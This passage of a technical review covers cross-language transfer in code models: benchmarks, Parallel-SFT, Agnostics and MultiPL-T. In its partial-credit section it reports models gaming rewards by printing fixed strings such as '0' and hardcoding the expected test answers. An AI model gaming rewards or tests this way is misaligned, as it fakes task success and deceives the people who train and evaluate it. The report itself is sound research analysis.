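Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 tied in Python, but in C and C++ Grok 4 scored 50 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models faced the same tasks, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. Either Grok 4 is much weaker in these languages or something in the setup, such as the way it issued build commands, stopped it from working. All nine models scored lower in Rust than in Python, but the published Rust percentages are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the set had only 35 tasks.

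The table is also internally inconsistent. GPT-4o's overall score is 16.9%, yet it scored 13% or less in every language group except PHP, where it scored 28.6%. Wang and colleagues report roughly 100 to 280 tasks per language, and even with 280 PHP tasks, the overall score could not exceed about 15.5%. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, so these results suggest that models differ by language but are not a reliable measure of how much.

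The newest of these benchmarks, by Kusama and colleagues, asks models to write a test that reproduces a reported bug, without fixing it. An attempt succeeds if at least one new test fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code, and if no test fails after the correction. They ran twelve combinations of model and harness on 340 tasks in eight languages. Python was the only language whose score was above the overall score in all twelve.

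Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's harness Claude Code, had the best overall result. It succeeded on 82.5% of tasks in Python, 71.1% in Rust, 52.5% in C++ and 50.0% in Java. Its average outside Python was 63%, a gap of 19.5 points (standard error about 6.6). For GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, the gap was 12.5 points (standard error about 8), though its best language was TypeScript, at 73.3% compared with 67.5% in Python.

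Some failures had more to do with how a project was set up than with its language. For a bug in Catch2, a C++ testing library, a model wrote four tests that all behaved correctly. Catch2 also has an older test that runs many tests together and compares their combined output with a saved copy. The new tests changed that output, so the older test failed and the attempt counted as a failure. In a Java project, a model reused an existing helper function that required an error message unrelated to the issue, so its test still failed after the bug was fixed.

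### Contamination, difficulty and model strength

In tests published the same year, Mythos 5 scored 92% outside Python and Opus 4.5 scored 15% in Go. Leaked solutions, different tasks and a stronger model are all plausible explanations for the gap.

All of these bug-fixing benchmarks take their issues and fixes from public projects, so a model may have seen a fix in training. It may also find one during the test, because the corrected code is often in the project's version history or can be found by web search. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of SWE-bench in which, for about a third of the successful patches, the issue or its comments contained the solution or a direct pointer to it. Leaks in every language would raise all scores towards the maximum and hide differences between languages.

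Khandpur's results show little sign of leakage for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which resolved 42% of the issues from 2021 or earlier, 46% of those from 2024 and 7 of the 16 from 2025. They don't rule out leakage for models trained after he published the set. Leakage alone also doesn't explain the low scores on Badertdinov and colleagues' tasks, which date from 2014 to 2025 and have equally public fixes. Still, solutions to a small, well-known benchmark are more likely to be discussed and copied online, so leakage may account for some of the disagreement.

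The evidence for task selection is stronger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored at most 16% on Rust in one benchmark and 58% in another published within months of it. Task selection also affects Multi-SWT-Bench, which combines the Multi-SWE-bench tasks with Python tasks. The developers' own test changes averaged 24 lines for the Python issues, compared with 87 for JavaScript and 294 for C++. Kusama and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the low C++ scores. Python's lead in all twelve combinations is weaker evidence than it looks, because all twelve were tested on the same Python tasks, which may have been easier.

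Model strength must also matter, because no change in the tasks can explain the rise from 43% to 92% on Multilingual. But Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5 were tested on different tasks, so comparing their results mixes the effect of a better model with that of easier or cleaner tasks. Running Mythos 5 on the 300 tasks that Opus 4.5 attempted would separate the two. For now, the evidence best supports the limited conclusion that by mid-2026 the strongest models could fix small, well-described bugs in popular projects almost as often outside Python as in it. Results still differed between languages for larger changes, messier issues and related skills such as writing tests, and an unknown part of those differences comes from the choice of tasks.

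### Working methods learned from Python

Some of what a model needs to fix bugs does not depend on the programming language. Wang and colleagues found that training small models on recorded solutions from Python projects helped them slightly in other languages. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder initially solved none of the 300 Multilingual tasks. After fine-tuning on about 5,000 of the Python recordings, it solved 5, and adding 800 recordings from the SWE-Bench++ tasks raised this to 20. The 32-billion-parameter version went from 4 to 12 with the Python recordings alone.

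In *XRepoSkill*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models written advice without changing their parameters. They began with public records of twelve models attempting the 500 Verified issues with the same harness. For issues that only some models solved, the researchers looked for the point where a successful attempt diverged from a failed one. A language model then wrote a candidate rule describing what the successful attempt did differently, and a small program to check whether any given attempt followed the rule.

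They estimated each rule's value by comparing attempts at the same issue, so that a habit common on easy issues would not look useful merely because easy issues get solved. If n₁ attempts at an issue followed the rule and a of them succeeded, while n₀ did not follow it and c of those succeeded, then

difference for the issue = a/n₁ − c/n₀

weight of the issue = n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)

The rule's gain is the weighted average of these differences. Suppose that on one issue, five of the six attempts that followed the rule succeeded, compared with three of the six that didn't follow it. The difference is 33 percentage points, with a weight of 3. On a second issue, nine of ten attempts succeeded with the rule and both attempts without it succeeded, a difference of −10 points with a weight of 1.67. The gain is (3 × 33.3 − 1.67 × 10) / 4.67, or about 18 points. The second issue has less weight because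 only two attempts didn't follow the rule. The gain is an association and does not prove that following the rule caused the success.

Guo and colleagues kept a rule only if similar behaviour turned up in at least two projects, and removed file names and other project-specific details. This left 36 rules. For each new issue, the model chose up to three of them, which went into its prompt. The two rules it chose most often make as much sense in Go as in Python: reproduce the reported failure before editing any code (58% of cases), and list the places that use a piece of shared code before changing it (40%).

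They tested the rules with three models on projects that had not supplied any of the recordings. In one test, they used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, after deleting each project's version history and cutting off network access. The other test used DeepSWE, whose 113 long tasks were new and had no public fix to copy. The average share of tasks resolved rose from 47.8% to 53.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 33.9% to 44.2% on DeepSWE. Most of these scores come from single runs, but four repeated runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on DeepSWE gave a similar improvement, from 45.6% to 58.6%.

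About two-thirds of the tasks were in languages other than Python. For individual languages, Guo and colleagues compare their rules only with two rival methods, STAIR and Trace2Skill, which learned from the same Python recordings. These are the differences in resolved rate for the groups with more than six tasks:

| Test and language | Tasks | Against STAIR | Against Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
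| SWE-bench Pro, Python | 69 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Go | 73 | +2.7 | +4.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro, JavaScript | 52 | +6.4 | +4.5 |
| DeepSWE, Python | 34 | +5.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSWE, Go | 34 | +2.0 | +3.9 |
| DeepSWE, TypeScript | 35 | +21.0 | +10.5 |

A lead over a rival doesn't show that the rules improved on having none, because the rival's advice could have done harm in that language. The overall scores still make real gains outside Python very likely. If the rules had helped only in Python, the Python score on DeepSWE would have needed to rise by about 34 points to lift the total by 10.3. The figures don't show how the gain divides between Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and several of the differences in the table are only one or two tasks per model.

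## Reinforcement learning in one language, testing in another

Written advice and recorded solutions from Python projects can help a model in other languages. Reinforcement learning builds on the model's own successful programs. If those are all in Python, the training could improve the model's general problem-solving or only its Python. In the most direct test, *Parallel-SFT*, Wu and colleagues from Meta and MIT trained models in one programming language and tested them in another.

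Earlier work on human languages gave reason to expect transfer. A model fine-tuned for a task in English can often do the same task in German without German examples of it, if its pretraining included German text.

### Gains that stay in the source language

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 6,617 Codeforces problems and tested it on 377 others. Each run trained the model in one source language, and the target languages for testing were Go, PHP and Ruby. For each target, they compared training in the target itself with training in each of ten other languages: the two remaining targets, Python, C, C++, Java, C#, JavaScript, Bash and Lua. The problems and tests were the same for every language.

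Training in the target language raised pass@1 steadily. Training in another language, averaged over the ten, raised it only slightly and sometimes lowered it (negative transfer). The published curves show only this average, so they could hide a few source languages that help a great deal.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained on preferences between answers, which might have affected the result. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment from the base model, with their own supervised fine-tuning in the source language, and again found little transfer.

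Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues ran a similar test on five other small models. They trained each model on Codeforces problems in Lua, Julia or R, one language per run, then tested it in all three languages on 499 LiveCodeBench problems. The table gives changes in pass@1, in percentage points, averaged over the three runs for each model.

| Model | Change in the trained language | Change in the other two languages | Range in the other two |
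|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | +9.7 | −3.9 | −7.0 to −1.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | +13.3 | −2.0 | −3.0 to −1.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | +2.4 | +1.3 | +0.1 to +3.8 |
| Phi 4 Mini | +3.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 to +1.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +5.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 to +0.5 |

The paper cites these results as evidence that training in one language does not harm others. That is roughly true of three of the models, but both Qwen models got worse in every untrained low-resource language. After training in Lua, for example, Qwen 3 4B dropped from 10% to 3% in R. The Qwen starting scores are whole numbers, while most of the later scores have two decimals, so the starting scores may come from a separate evaluation. Rounding alone would explain at most half a point of any change. Python scores moved by less than three points in all fifteen runs.

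Whether performance drops in other languages therefore seems to depend on the model. The two models that improved most in the trained language also declined most in the others, but five models are too few to establish a rule. Neither paper classifies the errors behind the declines, so it is unclear whether the models forgot the other languages' syntax or carried over patterns from the trained language.

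Another possible cause is too little exposure to the test language in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that gains from reinforcement learning carried over to a new context only if pretraining had included some examples of that context, and about 1% was enough. That study did not test programming languages. A complete lack of exposure cannot explain the failures in Go, PHP and Ruby, because direct training in those languages worked, and that training could not have started unless the model could already write some passing programs in them.

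### Parallel programs

Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had not learned to connect equivalent programs in different languages. Ordinary text contains many translations that connect human languages. The researchers cite an earlier finding that 0.34% of the training data for Google's PaLM model contained sentences alongside their translations, more than 30 million pairs. But a code file rarely contains the same program in two languages. Programmers also use languages for different purposes, so a Python script for training a language model seldom has a counterpart in Ruby.

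Some skill transfers between languages in pretraining. Yang and colleagues compared training twice on the same 64 billion tokens of code in one language with training once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens in a second language. For six of their seven languages, adding the second language reduced prediction error more than repeating the first. The exception was Python, whose error rose slightly with every second language except Java. They also found that putting programs next to their translations in the training text improved both code translation and code generation.

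Parallel-SFT adds the missing connections during supervised fine-tuning. It trains the model on parallel programs, which do the same job in different languages. For instance, one training example might ask for a binary search in Python and another for the same thing in Java. The examples are separate, but their nearly identical requests link the two programs.

To make these programs, the researchers collected Python solutions from two sets of programming problems, leaving out the Codeforces problems, which they were saving for later training and testing. Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger Meta model, translated the solutions into the other languages. About 57% of its translations passed the problems' tests, and the researchers discarded the rest. This left 3,111 questions, with an average of 181 working solutions per question in each language.

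### The three training mixtures

The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on a general set of instructions and answers, in which they had replaced the 142,000 coding examples with their own. They compared three ways of choosing these examples:

| Mixture | Languages | Examples per language | Questions per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language | 1 (the source) | 142,000 | 3,111 |
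| Non-parallel | 8 | 17,750 | about 389 |
| Parallel | 8 | 17,750 | 3,111 |

Every mixture has about 46 solutions per question. The parallel mixture spreads these over eight languages, with five or six in each. In the non-parallel mixture, all the solutions to a question are in the same language, so the model may learn binary search only in Java and a sorting method only in C++.

A model trained on eight languages could transfer better simply because it has seen more languages. Comparing the parallel mixture only with the single-language one would not separate that benefit from the benefit of seeing matching programs. The non-parallel mixture is needed to separate them because it has the same eight languages, the same questions overall and the same number of examples as the parallel mixture.

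The parallel mixture also covers eight times as many questions in each language, and this variety could itself help. A result in the paper's appendix makes that explanation less likely. When the researchers did both the reinforcement learning and the testing in Python, the parallel model reached 12.4% and the non-parallel model 12.5%, so having seen Python solutions to 3,111 questions gave no advantage over having seen them for about 389. However, 500 steps of reinforcement learning in Python may have erased an earlier advantage, and variety could matter more for transfer than for performance in Python itself.

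### Results for writing programs

Each fine-tuned model was then trained with reinforcement learning in C++ or Python and tested in Go, PHP and Ruby. None of the test languages appeared in the fine-tuning mixtures, although the base model had some ability in them from pretraining. With C++ as the source, the non-parallel model transferred better than the single-language model, and the parallel model transferred better than both throughout training. The parallel mixture also gave the best transfer overall. The pass@8 scores showed the same pattern.

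The researchers also tested the languages in the eight-language mixtures, except the source. They compared the results with those of a model whose coding examples and reinforcement learning were all in the target language. With Python as the source, the parallel model performed better on average than this target-language model, even though the parallel model's reinforcement learning was in Python.

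Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may learn more effectively in a language it knows well. The comparison does not isolate that effect, because the parallel model's fine-tuning covered the target language alongside seven others, while the target-language model's covered only the target. A fairer comparison would include a model with parallel fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the target language. If that model did best, the usual advice to train in the language of interest would still hold.

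The size of these advantages is hard to judge, because the transfer results appear only as curves. The shaded bands around the curves also probably understate the uncertainty. For the parallel model's 12.36% in Python, the published 95% interval runs from 11.22% to 13.60%. This is close to what one gets by treating all 3,016 programs, eight for each of the 377 problems, as independent:

1.96 × √(0.1236 × 0.8764 / 3016) = 1.2 percentage points

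Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be 377 independent results and the margin of error would be 3.3 points. Comparisons between mixtures are more reliable than that margin suggests, because all the models attempted the same problems. Scores also vary between training runs. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B in Lua three times with the same group size and temperature, it scored 19.9%, 21.6% and 23.0%.

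### Results for judging programs

The second task was code validation, in which the model reads a problem and a proposed solution and decides whether the solution is correct. Developers can use such a model to score programs during reinforcement learning when there are no tests or running the code takes a lot of time or compute.

For validation, Wu and colleagues used human submissions to Codeforces. Each test set had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would score 50%. They trained on 6,400 submissions in C++ or Python. The pattern was broadly the same as for writing code, and the parallel mixture gave the best transfer. They had too few submissions in the target languages to train a target-language model, so they could not test whether transfer also beats direct training here.

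A related experiment suggests that training a model to read Python can also help it read other languages. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to predict the output of Python programs. They used supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO with rewards for tracking the program's variables correctly as well as for the final answer. The trained model averaged 82.6% accuracy on three Python tests, compared with 70.4% for the original model with the best prompt they tried.

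Accuracy on the same kind of task rose by an average of 3.1 points across 17 programming languages with no further training. Ruby rose from 28.9% to 48.9% and C++ from 36.0% to 46.8%, while Rust rose only from 43% to 45%. Without Ruby, the average gain would be about two points.

Supervised fine-tuning alone brought the Python average to 72.7%, so most of the improvement there came from reinforcement learning. Qin and colleagues do not give this breakdown for the other languages, where the gain could have come from either stage. The training made models better at predicting what programs do but hardly affected code generation, even in Python, where the average over five tests rose by 0.1 points.

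### Shared representations inside the model

Wu and colleagues also tried to explain why parallel programs help. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. If a model has learned what programs do, and not just how they look, a Go program and its PHP translation should have similar representations.

The researchers took 312 programs for questions the models had not seen and had them translated into Go, PHP and Ruby. They gave each program to the model twice in a row and averaged the representations of the tokens in the second copy. The model processes text from left to right, so with the repetition even the first token in the second copy can reflect the whole program.

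They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. High values can be misleading, because a model may place all programs close together regardless of what the programs do. Two further measures address this.

Retrieval accuracy is the share of programs whose own translation is closer than any of the other 311 programs in that language. Random guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time. The other measure subtracts the similarity of unrelated programs:

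adjusted similarity = cos(program, its translation) − cos(program, an unrelated program)

Suppose one model gives translations a similarity of 0.95 and unrelated programs 0.93, while another gives 0.70 and 0.40. The first has the higher raw similarity, but the second separates translations from unrelated programs much more clearly, with an adjusted similarity of 0.30 compared with 0.02.

The parallel model did best on both measures, followed by the non-parallel model and then the single-language model. Similarity between equivalent programs was highest in the middle layers. The early layers process the syntax of a particular language and the last layers produce it, so representations of what a program does are most likely to form in between. The parallel model's adjusted similarity was close to that of the other models in the first and last layers but clearly higher in the middle.

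These results fit the idea that shared representations let improvements in Python carry over to Go, but they do not establish it. The choice of mixture affected both the representations and the transfer, so one need not have caused the other. Parallel examples might, for instance, teach the model to follow a request for a particular language more reliably and also make its representations more alike. The comparison also included only three mixtures, and many factors could put three models in the same order.

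The similarity may not entirely reflect function either. The translating model was instructed to follow the style of the Python original, including its comments, so the Go and PHP versions of a program probably share many names and comments, which would make them easier to match. All three models had these clues, so the clues alone don't explain the differences between them, but parallel training may have made a model better at using them. A stronger test would disrupt the shared representations without changing the training data, then check whether reinforcement learning in Python still helped in Go.

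### When transfer is needed

When the task is writing code, a developer can usually avoid the problem by training in the target language. Codeforces tests work in any language, so to train in Go, the developer can tell the model to answer in Go and run the result with Go's compiler. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe transfer in code generation as mainly a scientific question. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained models in languages much rarer than Go.

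Code validation is a better practical case for training in one language and testing in another, because each problem must include a program to judge, and suitable examples are scarce in some languages. The researchers' balanced test sets had 75,194 submissions in Java but only 992 in PHP. A developer could still have a model write PHP programs and label them by running the tests, although machine-written mistakes may differ from human ones.

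The experiments are also narrow. Both used versions of one eight-billion-parameter model, which does not reason at length before answering and solved only about one in eight of the Python problems after training. Go, PHP and Ruby have far more public code than Julia or Fortran. The researchers expect their method to work for larger reasoning models and coding agents but did not test either.

### A reward for faster programs

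The transfer tests so far rewarded correct answers. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, rewarded speed as well. They trained Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode turned off, on 1,413 tasks in C++, C, CUDA, Go, Java and Python, more than 60% of them in C++. Each task came with a slow baseline program and a fast one by an expert. The main part of the reward for a correct program was the share of the gap between them that it closed:

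share closed = (baseline time − program's time) / (baseline time − expert's time)

The result is limited to between 0 and 1. A correct program gets a bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline and another 0.10 for matching the expert. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program 2 seconds and the model's program 4 seconds, the model's program closes 6/8 of the gap between the baseline and the expert and receives 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91.

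Programs that failed received rewards between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on whether they compiled and ran. These small differences let GRPO learn even from a group in which every attempt fails, as long as some get further than others. On 306 new tasks from the same benchmark, the share of correct programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6% and the share that beat the baseline from 8.2% to 46.4%.

The researchers then tested the model on EffiBench-X, a separate benchmark, in C++, Python, Java, Go and JavaScript. Correctness hardly changed. Much of the improvement on the original benchmark came from fewer compilation failures, which Jing and colleagues attribute partly to the model learning to return a complete replacement file in the required form. On problems the model solved both before and after training, its programs ran 3.9% faster on average, and 57.9% of them were faster than before.

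Of the five languages, only JavaScript was missing from the training tasks, and the paper gives no separate result for it. If the languages had equal weight and JavaScript did not improve, a gain of about 4.9% in the other four would produce the same average. The result is therefore modest evidence of transfer to a new benchmark but hardly any of transfer to a new language. The average gain may also be partly due to chance, since the paper reports no significance test, and versions trained with other rewards ranged from 2.9% slower to 1.1% faster.

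### Larger reasoning models

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a large reasoning model by reinforcement learning in one programming language and measures the effect in others. Several studies come close but leave out a necessary part.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,700 tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, including DeepSWE, where the share of tasks it solved rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. DeepSWE covers five programming languages, but the paper does not list the languages of the training tasks or break the results down by language, so the gain could come from languages the model had practised.

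Other studies report results across languages but do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on recorded work in Python. Adding an initial stage with 300,000 recordings made without running any code raised its score on SWE-bench Multilingual above the 30.8% it reached without that stage. The model learned by imitating these recordings, without reinforcement learning. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports better results on SWE-bench Multilingual after training in separate skills such as finding and repairing faulty code, especially when there was little further training data. That training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so either could have produced the improvement.

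## Training directly in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran

Training a model directly in the target language avoids relying on transfer from other languages, but it requires enough problems with reliable tests. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues designed Agnostics to make existing problems usable in almost any language.

### One verifier for every language

Like Multi-LCB, Agnostics has models write complete programs and checks only what the programs print for a given input. The same verifier therefore works for Lua, Fortran or any other language that runs from a command line.

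The researchers give an example from MBPP, a collection of 974 basic Python exercises:

| | Original exercise | Rewritten exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a Python function that identifies non-prime numbers | Read an integer of at least 2 and print "True" if it is not prime, otherwise "False" |
| First test | `is_not_prime(2)` returns `False` | Input 2, output False |
| Second test | `is_not_prime(10)` returns `True` | Input 10, output True |

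The open model Qwen3-32B did the rewriting in less than an hour on two GPUs, and 776 of the exercises could be converted. Its instructions required exact conventions, such as rounding decimals to four places and putting each row of a table on its own line. The rewritten task still explicitly asks for Python's spelling, "True", which Lua and R programs must produce deliberately because those languages normally print "true" and "TRUE" respectively.

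Problems from Codeforces needed little rewriting. The researchers kept only those with a single correct output for each input, which left 5,369 problems for training and 105 for testing.

A short configuration file then adapts the problems and the verifier to a language. The one for R has four settings:

| Setting | Content for R |
|---|---|
| Install | The command that installs R and a standard set of data packages |
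| Filename | `snippet.R` |
| Execute | `Rscript snippet.R` |
| Prompt | Use R version 4, read input with `readLines` in the form shown, and print with `cat` |

The R prompt is detailed because R has three sets of input functions but only one portable way to read standard input. The Lua prompt specifies only the language version. The Fortran file adds a compile command.

Qwen 3 4B, the main model in the study, almost never wrote a working program in OCaml or Fortran. For these two languages, the researchers collected faulty programs and asked OpenAI's o3 to identify the misconceptions behind them. They added o3's advice to the training prompt, including a reminder that Fortran arrays start at 1 by default. Configuring each language took about an hour. The researchers left the advice out when they tested the trained models, so the scores reflect what the models had learned.

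### The training run

Each model trained in one language and went through the 5,369 problems once, with reasoning mode off if it had one. Each update used four problems, with 32 attempts per problem. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. A full run therefore scored about 172,000 programs.

Many of those programs misbehaved, so the verifier needed several limits. A limit on compile time stops Julia programs whose macros (code that generates more code) expand without end, and a limit on run time stops infinite loops. Because a faulty program can print tens of gigabytes in 30 seconds, the verifier keeps at most 5 MB of output and kills any program that exceeds this. Programs run in isolated containers with restricted memory and processor time. The verifier reuses these containers because starting a new one takes about a hundred times as long.

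### Learning from a success rate of 0.09%

Qwen 3 4B had very few successes to learn from in Fortran. When the researchers sampled as many programs from the untrained model as a training run uses, only 158 passed, or 0.09%. If every problem had that success rate, the chance of at least one success in a group of 32 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0009)³² = 2.8%

That comes to about 150 of the 5,369 groups. The others would contain only failures, so the model would learn nothing from them. With four groups per update, about one update in nine would change the model.

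Differences in problem difficulty lower this figure. Suppose all the successes came from the easiest 1% of problems, each with a success rate of 9%. About 95% of the groups for those problems would contain a success, but these successful groups would make up less than 1% of all groups, or about 50 in the whole run.

Learning is still possible because GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage. When only one program in a group of n passes, its advantage is √(n − 1). In a group of 32 this is 5.57, while each failing program gets −0.18. The successful program also contains Fortran declarations and input statements that the model can reuse in other problems, so one success can make later ones more likely. Rewards were zero for the first several updates and then rose. Over the whole run, 11,400 programs (6.64%) passed, 72 times as many as the untrained model produced.

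Rejection sampling, which collects correct programs first and then fine-tunes on them, would require a lot of compute because the untrained model rarely succeeds. With the same number of attempts, the untrained model would supply only 158 examples. Reinforcement learning uses each success to improve the model that generates the next attempts.

### Why partial credit failed

Partial credit, a possible remedy for groups in which every attempt fails, did worse than the all-or-nothing reward in Lua. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B twice with a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without error but gave a wrong answer. These two models scored 13.3% and 15.6% on the 105 held-out Codeforces problems, compared with 24.8% for a model trained on the all-or-nothing reward.

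The models often earned the 0.2 by announcing a "draft" answer and submitting a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". In another trial, the researchers gave partial credit for passing only the tests shown in the problem statement, and the models tended to write the expected answers to those tests directly into their programs.

GRPO can give a small partial reward a large effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which removes their scale. If no program in a group passes, a reward of 0.2 for running has the same effect as a reward of 1. For example, if half the programs run and half crash, those that run get an advantage of +1 and those that crash get −1 with either reward. On hard problems, where full solutions are rare, training therefore pushes the model strongly towards any program that runs.

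Credit for each test passed is harder to exploit than credit for merely running, but it may not help much either. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with all-or-nothing rewards on LiveCodeBench and LeetCode problems, in four comparisons covering three models and two reinforcement learning methods. With partial credit, average pass@1 changed by between −2.2 and +0.3 points, and pass@16 fell by about two points each time. In the main GRPO run, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. The paper also found that the number of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. A sound program with one small mistake may fail nearly all the tests, and a crude shortcut may pass most of them.

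### Scores before and after training

The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks. Ag-LiveCodeBench-X consists of the 499 LiveCodeBench problems that used text input and output. The other, *MultiPL-E* (2022), is an older and easier set based on the 164 Python problems OpenAI wrote to test Codex. A conventional program translates each problem's comment, function signature and tests from Python into the new language. This works because nearly all the tests compare a function's result with a simple value, such as a number or a list. The first version covered 18 languages besides Python, and each needs a translator of about 500 lines.

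These are the pass@1 scores on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, in percent, before and after training. Each score after training comes from a separate model trained in that language.

| Model | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 11 → 23 | 10 → 22 | 10 → 15 | 1 → 7 | 0 → 15 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 11 → 25 | 9 → 25 | 9 → 19 | 0 → 7 | 0 → 17 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 1 → 8 | 2 → 8 | 2 → 6 | – | – |
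| Phi 4 Mini | 8 → 12 | 8 → 8 | 5 → 12 | – | – |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 8 → 9 | 5 → 9 | 8 → 10 | – | – |

On MultiPL-E, the researchers report scores for three languages:

| Model | Lua | Julia | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 → 64 | 51 → 54 | 36 → 43 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 63 → 68 | 53 → 61 | 44 → 52 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 11 → 14 | 12 → 14 | 18 → 21 |
| Phi 4 Mini | 40 → 41 | 39 → 43 | 34 → 35 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 40 → 42 | 54 → 55 | 37 → 52 |

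The Qwen models improved most on contest problems. In Fortran, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17% in a 2025 comparison, above the 12% for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking, although Sonnet is far better at programming in general. By 2026, the strongest agents were solving nearly all of a set of LiveCodeBench problems in OCaml.

Some of the smaller gains are doubtful. The paper describes the last three models as improving in every language, but a more precise table shows Phi 4 Mini's Julia score falling from 8.1% to 7.7% after training. The 23% for Qwen 3 4B in Lua is the highest of the three runs mentioned earlier. MultiPL-E has only about 160 problems per language, so a rise of one or two points means little by itself. But all fifteen MultiPL-E scores rose, which would be unlikely if training had no effect.

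The models also improved on MultiPL-E, where problems ask for functions, so they learned more than how to read and print text. These gains were mostly smaller than those on contest problems, and part of the contest gain probably comes from better input handling. For instance, the Qwen models' earlier R scores were measured without the prompt's advice on `readLines`.

Training also changed the kinds of errors in Qwen 3 4B's OCaml programs. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 label mistakes in five programs for each of 100 problems. After training, the share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Claude found faulty algorithms in 25% of programs, up from 18%, perhaps because they are easier to spot in a program with fewer basic mistakes.

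Both Qwen models got worse in the low-resource languages they were not trained on, so a user may need a separate model for each language.

The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Two small models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, did not improve, possibly because the Codeforces problems were too hard for them. When Qwen 3 4B trained on the easy MBPP exercises instead, it reached only 15% in Lua and Julia on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X. Its MultiPL-E score rose from 51% to 62% in Julia but fell from 61% to 51% in Lua. The paper does not discuss the fall, but if its table swaps the two scores after training, the score in each language barely changed.

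### Translating and filtering examples

Before Agnostics, some of the same researchers had tried to create good examples for supervised fine-tuning. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, translated Python functions into Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket. Their method, MultiPL-T, has four main steps:

1. Select Python functions that have a description and use only the standard library. This reduced 22 million functions to about 432,000.
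2. Have a language model write tests, run them on the Python code and keep functions whose tests exercise at least 90% of the lines. About 133,000 remained.
3. Have a language model translate each function 50 times, or 100 times for OCaml, and use MultiPL-E's translators to convert the tests.
4. Keep the translations that pass, then remove near-duplicates.

This produced between 37,000 and 49,000 examples per language. The model only has to translate a function correctly once in many attempts, so even a weak model can supply correct examples. The researchers used StarCoderBase-15B for the translations and then fine-tuned several models on them, including the much larger CodeLlama-70B. These are the MultiPL-E scores before and after:

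| Language | StarCoderBase-15B | CodeLlama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 6.9 → 19.9 | 23.2 → 29.3 |
| Racket | 11.8 → 21.0 | 21.9 → 33.1 |
| R | 10.2 → 17.3 | 23.0 → 28.5 |
| Julia | 21.1 → 35.2 | 41.9 → 44.5 |
| Lua | 26.6 → 31.0 | 41.7 → 44.9 |

The later scores are slightly flattering, because the researchers tested each model after every pass through the data and reported the best result.

Much of the improvement came from filtering the translations with tests in the last step. StarCoderBase-15B fine-tuned on unfiltered Racket translations scored 11.6%, no better than before. Fine-tuning the smaller StarCoderBase-1B on the original Python functions did not improve its Python score, which went from 15.1% to 15.0%. Those functions were already in its pretraining data, whereas the translations were new.

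MultiPL-T takes more work per language than Agnostics because someone has to write a translator for tests and function signatures. The language's data types must also have close equivalents in Python. For example, a Python argument that may be missing becomes OCaml's `option` type, where the string "y" is written `Some "y"`. MultiPL-T also needs Python code to translate, while Agnostics needs only the problem and its tests. The later *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) also starts from checked Python programs but uses the resulting collection to train models to translate between many languages.

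Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 for Fortran solutions to 2,000 problems and fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the 1,987 responses they received. The fine-tuned model scored 3%, compared with 15% after reinforcement learning. They don't mention removing incorrect solutions, and the count suggests that they kept every response. Since Sonnet solved only 12% of the benchmark, many of the examples were probably wrong. The result doesn't show how well imitation would work with checked solutions.

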